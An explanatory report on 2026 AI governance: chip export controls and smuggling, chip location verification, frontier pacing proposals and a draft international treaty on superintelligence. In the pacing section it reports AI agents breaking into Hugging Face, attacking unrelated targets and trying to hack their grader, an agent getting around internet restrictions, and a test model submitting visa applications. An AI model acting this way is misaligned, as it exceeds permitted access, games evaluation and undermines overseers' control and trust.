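The administration reversed itself faster on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 limits, blocking its sale in April 2025 and allowing it again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He wanted the limit set just above China's own abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. China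 then restricted imports of the H20.

BIS made a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies, then suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. The suspension followed trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

A month later President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with a 25% fee for the US government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Supporters argued that the sales would protect America's market share and its lead in AI. Press reports also cited Huawei's claimed progress as a reason. Moolenaar replied that Huawei had made that progress with parts obtained illegally from Taiwan and South Korea, according to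 The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese buyers, who had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026, but few of them arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said in July that shipments had begun but were very small, and that Nvidia has since stopped them.

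No government justified these decisions by saying that advanced AI had become less dangerous. Controls that governments relax to secure magnets or market share are not very durable, and even a short lapse can undo much of their effect. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A country that had bought no chips for years could therefore make up more than half of its shortfall in a single year of normal purchases.

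### The position in December 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in other countries' data centres. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. Anyone selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold. Sellers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, and if it refuses to provide them, BIS presumes the seller knew the threshold was exceeded. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting those.

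The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule and added licence requirements for six countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress to pass a law covering it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

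Three bills would put more of the controls into law:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring the owner's inventory.
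- The MATCH Act would direct officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, and then to impose American controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML.

In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. Equipment makers had already won one concession, since the MATCH Act no longer bans them outright from servicing restricted machines in China.

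The bills gained support after Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. American officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had defeated a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. Chance therefore also played a large part in the tightening of 2026, but a law would be harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule.

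### Smuggling and the gap in computing power

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power but 3% of the world's.

Epoch made this estimate in two ways. The first started with court cases and press investigations, which covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total for doubtful allegations, then raised it for undetected smuggling, guessing that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates used some of the same reports, and the detection rate is very uncertain.

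Other evidence also points to a large trade. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites customs records for 2024–25 in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

Even so, the controls have left China far behind in hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. The controls don't explain all of this difference, because American companies also have much more money to spend. But the requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they could get.

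The gap between the two countries' models is smaller. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from published research, train on the outputs of American models and make more efficient use of the chips they have. If the gap stays that small, the controls delay dangerous capabilities in China by months, though they may also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run.

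### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets a manufacturer or government check that a chip has not left its approved country. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because its reply can't arrive faster than the signal travels.

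A location check also has to verify the chip's identity, or the smuggler could leave a different device in Singapore to respond in its place. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from network delays and data from the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On the newest chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

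An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips this year, so the requirement covers the equivalent of less than 2% of one year's sales.

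The software can't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong place, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. It also doesn't show who is using a chip, which matters as much as location when companies can rent computing power from abroad. Still, it could make disputes like the one over Megaspeed easier to settle. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang has said Nvidia counted every one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

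### Keeping a lead or limiting the danger

Some people defend chip controls as a way to keep the United States ahead of China, and others as a way to stop anyone, including American companies, from building dangerous AI. The controls mostly serve the first purpose. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were needed to deny China chips "critical for military advantage", and the main export control law is meant to limit other countries' military potential. The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by giving American companies first claim on advanced chips, which could have sped up their work.

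There are partial exceptions. The diffusion rule aimed to keep advanced models away from "malicious actors" (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025), but it left American developers free to train any model they liked. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two models made by the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw public access to them. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Export law can therefore interrupt a release, but the order did not stop Anthropic from training more powerful models.

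As part of a pivotal process, chip controls therefore have a serious gap. They slow the spread of dangerous capabilities that Yudkowsky predicted, but they do not restrain the leading American AI companies, which will probably reach the most dangerous capabilities first.

### Preparing for an agreement, or preventing one

Inspectors who register and check chips under a treaty would need to know where the chips are. Export controls are already creating some of the necessary records, software and expertise. They also keep production of the best chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. And they give the United States something to offer, since China might accept inspections in return for better chips. So far, though, Washington has traded access to chips for minerals and money, and has obtained no public commitment on AI safety.

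The opposing argument is that controls lead China to expect hostility, which makes cooperation in a stag hunt like Carlsmith's less likely. Unlike countries outside the Montreal Protocol, China cannot end the restrictions by joining a treaty, so its natural response is to smuggle chips and build its own. American tracking of chips can add to the suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A treaty would need a tracking system that both sides could inspect.

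The claim that controls spurred China's chip industry is only partly convincing. China was already subsidising the industry heavily years before 2022, and its limits on H20 imports suggest that it wants independence even when American chips are available. IFP, another Washington think tank, argues that China would protect demand for Huawei's chips anyway, so American sales would do little to slow its growth. Controls have probably made China's push for independence more urgent, but they have also denied it the equipment it needs to succeed quickly. Diplomacy has also continued under the controls, and Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect.

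Both arguments depend on how long China needs foreign technology. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but it expects the gap in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Once China can make enough good chips itself, the offer of American ones will be worth much less, and any agreement will need inspectors in Chinese chip factories too.

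## The attempt to pace frontier AI in 2026

Chip controls leave the leading American AI companies free to develop AI as fast as they can. In September 2026, the heads of three of those companies publicly supported slowing down. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capability advances across several developers at once. It is the closest thing so far to a pivotal process under way.

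### How the alarm grew

The discussion opened in June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. In its full form, an AI system would build its own successor without human help. Anthropic thought this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it could happen before governments were ready and make it easier for people to lose control of AI.

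Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that safety research and social institutions could catch up, but it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had an accelerator but no brake. According to Channels TV, Anthropic said a real pause would require major companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. It expected this to be harder than nuclear arms control because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

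In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but the agents' behavior alarmed people. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Amodei wrote that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

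The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

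The statement asked for the ability to slow down, and a chief scientist's signature did not oblige a company to change its plans. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed it because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, a public list of names from rival companies could change what each company expects the others to do. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

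OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool-using work with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

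These pauses were more like an airline grounding its planes after an accident than like pacing, because each company was responding to its own security problems and decided for itself when to stop and restart. They do show that a developer can interrupt expensive training at short notice, which any pacing agreement would require.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. Hugging Face had been attacked, and AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building AI.

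He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He argued that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

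He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises about pace.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
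3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take the first step, the only one a company can take by itself. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. Zuckerberg opposed industry-wide coordination, so the second step lacked one of the largest American developers from the beginning.

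### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
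- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord resembles Amodei's first step and leaves out his second, which may explain why Zuckerberg could sign it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg already held that position, and he called the accord a significant positive step.

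The audits are also looser than in Amodei's version. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and conceded that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. For now the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

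On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

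The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. CNA (2026) reports what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring alignment and keeping models out of systems they should not enter.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

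The first deadline is three months after signature, which is quick compared with any of the treaties on ozone or weapons. The companies could move quickly partly because they had agreed to little. They face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

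### What pacing would mean in practice

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to define pacing more precisely. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

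Suppose the threshold is an AI system that can complete a month-long research project without help. A company that reached it would keep its staff and chips, but would move some of them off the search for better training methods. They might instead work on security, tools for monitoring AI agents, or adapting the company's current models for hospitals. The company could still earn money, so it would have less reason to resist than if it had to shut down its data centres.

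This plan depends on knowing how much of a company's research is done by AI, and most of that information never leaves the company. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish more of it voluntarily, and would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

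Even with good information, someone has to decide when a company has crossed a threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra already thought in November that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but her opinion did not oblige the company to do anything. Research is also hard to sort into risky and safe kinds. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the model a better research assistant, so a company under pressure could relabel much of its work as safety research.

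Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They recommend preparing for it anyway, partly because a public backlash against AI might otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

### A speed limit of 14 days

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from coordination among companies to legislation. He proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally.

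The speed limit is the most concrete of these. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to research more capable successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it helped build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. After releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier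 in November, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

How much time would the waiting period gain? Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Even that is too generous, because the company's older model can carry on with the research during each wait. If the older model works half as fast as the new one, each wait costs only half its length:

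| Length of each wait | Six waits in full | Delay if the older model works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's rule gains six weeks and the proposed law gains six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. One advantage of the waiting period is that it would slow development most when progress was fastest, because the greater the improvement from one model to the next, the less the older model can make up for the lack of the newer one.

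### What binds and what has happened

No law requires any company to pace its development. The statements, promises and practical steps of 2026 add up to this:

| Measure | Who has promised it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR has something close to this at Anthropic; OpenAI grants much less |
| Controls, auditors and board committees | The six companies in the accord | First deadlines on 31 December |
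| A wait before a new model helps build its successor | Anthropic | 14 days, under Anthropic's own rule |
| A later start for the next model | Anthropic | January at the earliest |
| A limit on pace across the industry | Nobody | Proposal only |
| Limits agreed with China | Nobody | The two governments have agreed on an incident hotline and further talks |

A company that breaks a public promise could still face a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. An executive order from June also gives the federal government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, but a review at that stage does not slow training.

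The measures that slow development come almost entirely from one company. Customers would have noticed very little slowdown in releases in autumn 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models after September, explaining that they meant to moderate the pace of this work, not stop it.

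### Losing the lead to China

American officials and technology executives have often argued that any slowdown would give China a decisive advantage. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

He answers that the United States has enough of a lead for a modest delay. He says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so Anthropic's six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If every American company observed the proposed wait, and each wait delayed them by 30 to 45 days as in the example above, the lead would last for four to twelve generations of models even if China did not slow down. The objection is therefore much weaker against pacing than against a long unilateral halt. But the lead would still run out eventually,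 so pacing cannot do without China's cooperation forever.

Zvi thinks the American lead over China is more secure than Amodei believes, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Those reasons would still apply if China agreed to stop, so China may not be his main objection.

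### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If three AI companies agreed not to train a larger model before July, a court might treat them much like three carmakers that agreed to hold back a better engine. Lawyers are already advising AI labs on this problem (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

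A company that delays its own model without an agreement runs much less antitrust risk, which may be one reason so much of the pacing so far has been unilateral. The accord avoids the antitrust problem by not mentioning pace. The FTC enforces antitrust law, so having its chairman on the task force could help companies learn what the government would tolerate, but his approval would not bind a private party who sued.

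A law that imposed the same wait on every company would remove the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Self-interest and misuse

Anthropic's warnings have tended to come at convenient moments. Its June report appeared days after it confidentially filed to go public, as Scientific American noted, and the November essay followed soon after its shares began trading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

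Anthropic could still be right despite its interest in the outcome, and its delay gives rivals that do not match it a chance to catch up. Its lobbying is better evidence of what it wants. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law, agrees with much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. It conflicts with Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to go further.

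Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Bullock's suggestion that someone should write the strong bill the essay describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it. This is a fair test, especially since Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

Other critics worry about what a regulator would do with the power to slow companies down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest laboratories to use their many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that a regulator would be too permissive. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how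 dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

A fixed 60-day waiting period is less vulnerable to both problems than a system of approvals, because officials need little judgement to apply it. They would still decide which models count as frontier models and when to extend a wait. Fist and colleagues would limit any regulator's powers to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid creating an agency likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

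### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics accept Amodei's account of the danger but think his remedy is far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but he revised this to 85 when he read about the 14-day wait. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

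Yoon's criticism is hard to answer with the waiting period alone, since progress can be very fast even if each model is delayed by a few weeks or months. Amodei would reply that his other principles matter too, including safety standards that a company must meet before advancing its models further. Strict standards that nobody yet knew how to meet would amount to a halt, while lenient ones would delay the same danger a little. Pacing would end the acute risk period only if researchers used the extra time to find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, and if every capable developer then adopted it.

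Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The Act would stop the American companies now in the lead, but a Chinese developer could continue unless the Chinese government agreed to a ban of its own.

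## A verified international halt to superintelligence development

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence in every country in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

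The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing systems. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the authors think might take decades.

### Limits on training

The treaty sets limits on the total compute used to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach this level.
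- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Companies could keep running older models that exceed the limit, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 such models. Many were freely available to download, so no government could recall them.

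The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten a limit immediately, which is much faster than any process in the Montreal Protocol, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

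### Finding the chips

Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered facility, though they could still use it remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find all these clusters and would then update their registers every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

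Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the power lines, and manufacturers have sales records. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters also use a lot of power and could conceal a data centre.

Smaller sites are much harder to find, but they also take longer to train a model:

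| Hidden chips, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

These are the authors' judgements, and they want the treaty to succeed. Even so, they expect governments to need until the second year to register the smallest clusters, although their text sets a deadline of 120 days. That delay matters little, since such a cluster would need two years to reach the limit. Sites with about 1,000 chips are more worrying, since even the authors' lowest estimate of the H100s smuggled into China, 100,000, would be enough for a hundred such sites.

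### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues describe several methods, some of which are ready to use:

- *Inspectors, cameras and seals.* The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.
- *Slow connections.* With 2025 methods, chips that are training a model have to exchange far more data than chips that are running one. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables between them.
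- *Repeating the work.* The operator declares what the chips have been doing, and inspectors rerun some of it to see whether they get the same result.
- *Controls built into the chips.* These could report or restrict what a chip does without an inspector present. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

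Inspectors could check computing jobs by repeating a small random sample of them. Suppose an operator disguises a banned training run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeat 1% of all jobs. If repeating a disguised job always exposes it, they have about a 95% chance of catching the operator. The method fails if the operator can hide some of the chips' work altogether, so it depends on an accurate count of the chips.

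If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its chips would have to be switched off. The treaty could therefore start before the verification technology was ready, but many customers might lose their AI services.

One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025 the authors thought that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to look for new training. By Amodei's account, models were already speeding up AI development a year later. To prevent such use, inspectors would also have to check what people ask existing models to do. The authors don't know how hard these checks would be, and warn that they may become impossible if models keep improving before a treaty takes effect.

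### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A limit on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, training an equally capable one will take 10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.2 years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.6 years.

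| Compute needed for the same result | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Today | Today |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's upper limit | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²² FLOP, where permission is no longer necessary | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits every year, but it would also have to lower the number of chips people may own without registering them. If that number started at 16 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below one within about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the authors think would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

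The treaty therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

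Relatively few people can do the restricted work. By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. Inspectors would interview people with these skills, track where they work and be stationed in the riskiest organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

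These restrictions would have serious drawbacks even if everyone obeyed them. Thousands of researchers would have to give up their field, and AI chips would stop becoming cheaper to run. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also raise a free-speech question that the Supreme Court has never settled. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The line between general and specific research is unclear too, since a more efficient way to train a protein model might also work for a language model.

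The ban on research would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Its proposers concede that a few people looking for a completely different way to build AI might need only ordinary computers. Such a group would be hard for inspectors to detect, as a small germ laboratory is.

### Who can refuse an inspection

If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and could receive up to 20 such visits a year. But the executive council would have to approve each visit by consensus. As long as the council's only members were the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory.

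The draft is weaker on this point than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no such veto. It is closer to the biological weapons treaty, which left the Soviet Union with one. A state's use of its veto would at least be a strong warning sign. Regular inspectors would also stay at registered data centres, but they would not see a secret site.

The draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to fill this gap. The two governments would each run their own checks, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Members would promise not to hide sites from each other's satellites. They would offer asylum to people who report violations and could not enforce secrecy agreements against them.

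One argument for relying on whistleblowers is that even a carefully divided secret project needs many people, any of whom might talk. But the first important defector from the huge Soviet biological weapons programme left about 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect. An AI project might need only weeks, so whistleblowers would have to come forward much sooner to stop it.

### Countries that stay out or leave

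Members could own AI chips under supervision, while non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This would give governments a reason to join even if they don't fear superintelligence, much as trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Non-members could still rent computing power in supervised data centres, although members could cut off that access too.

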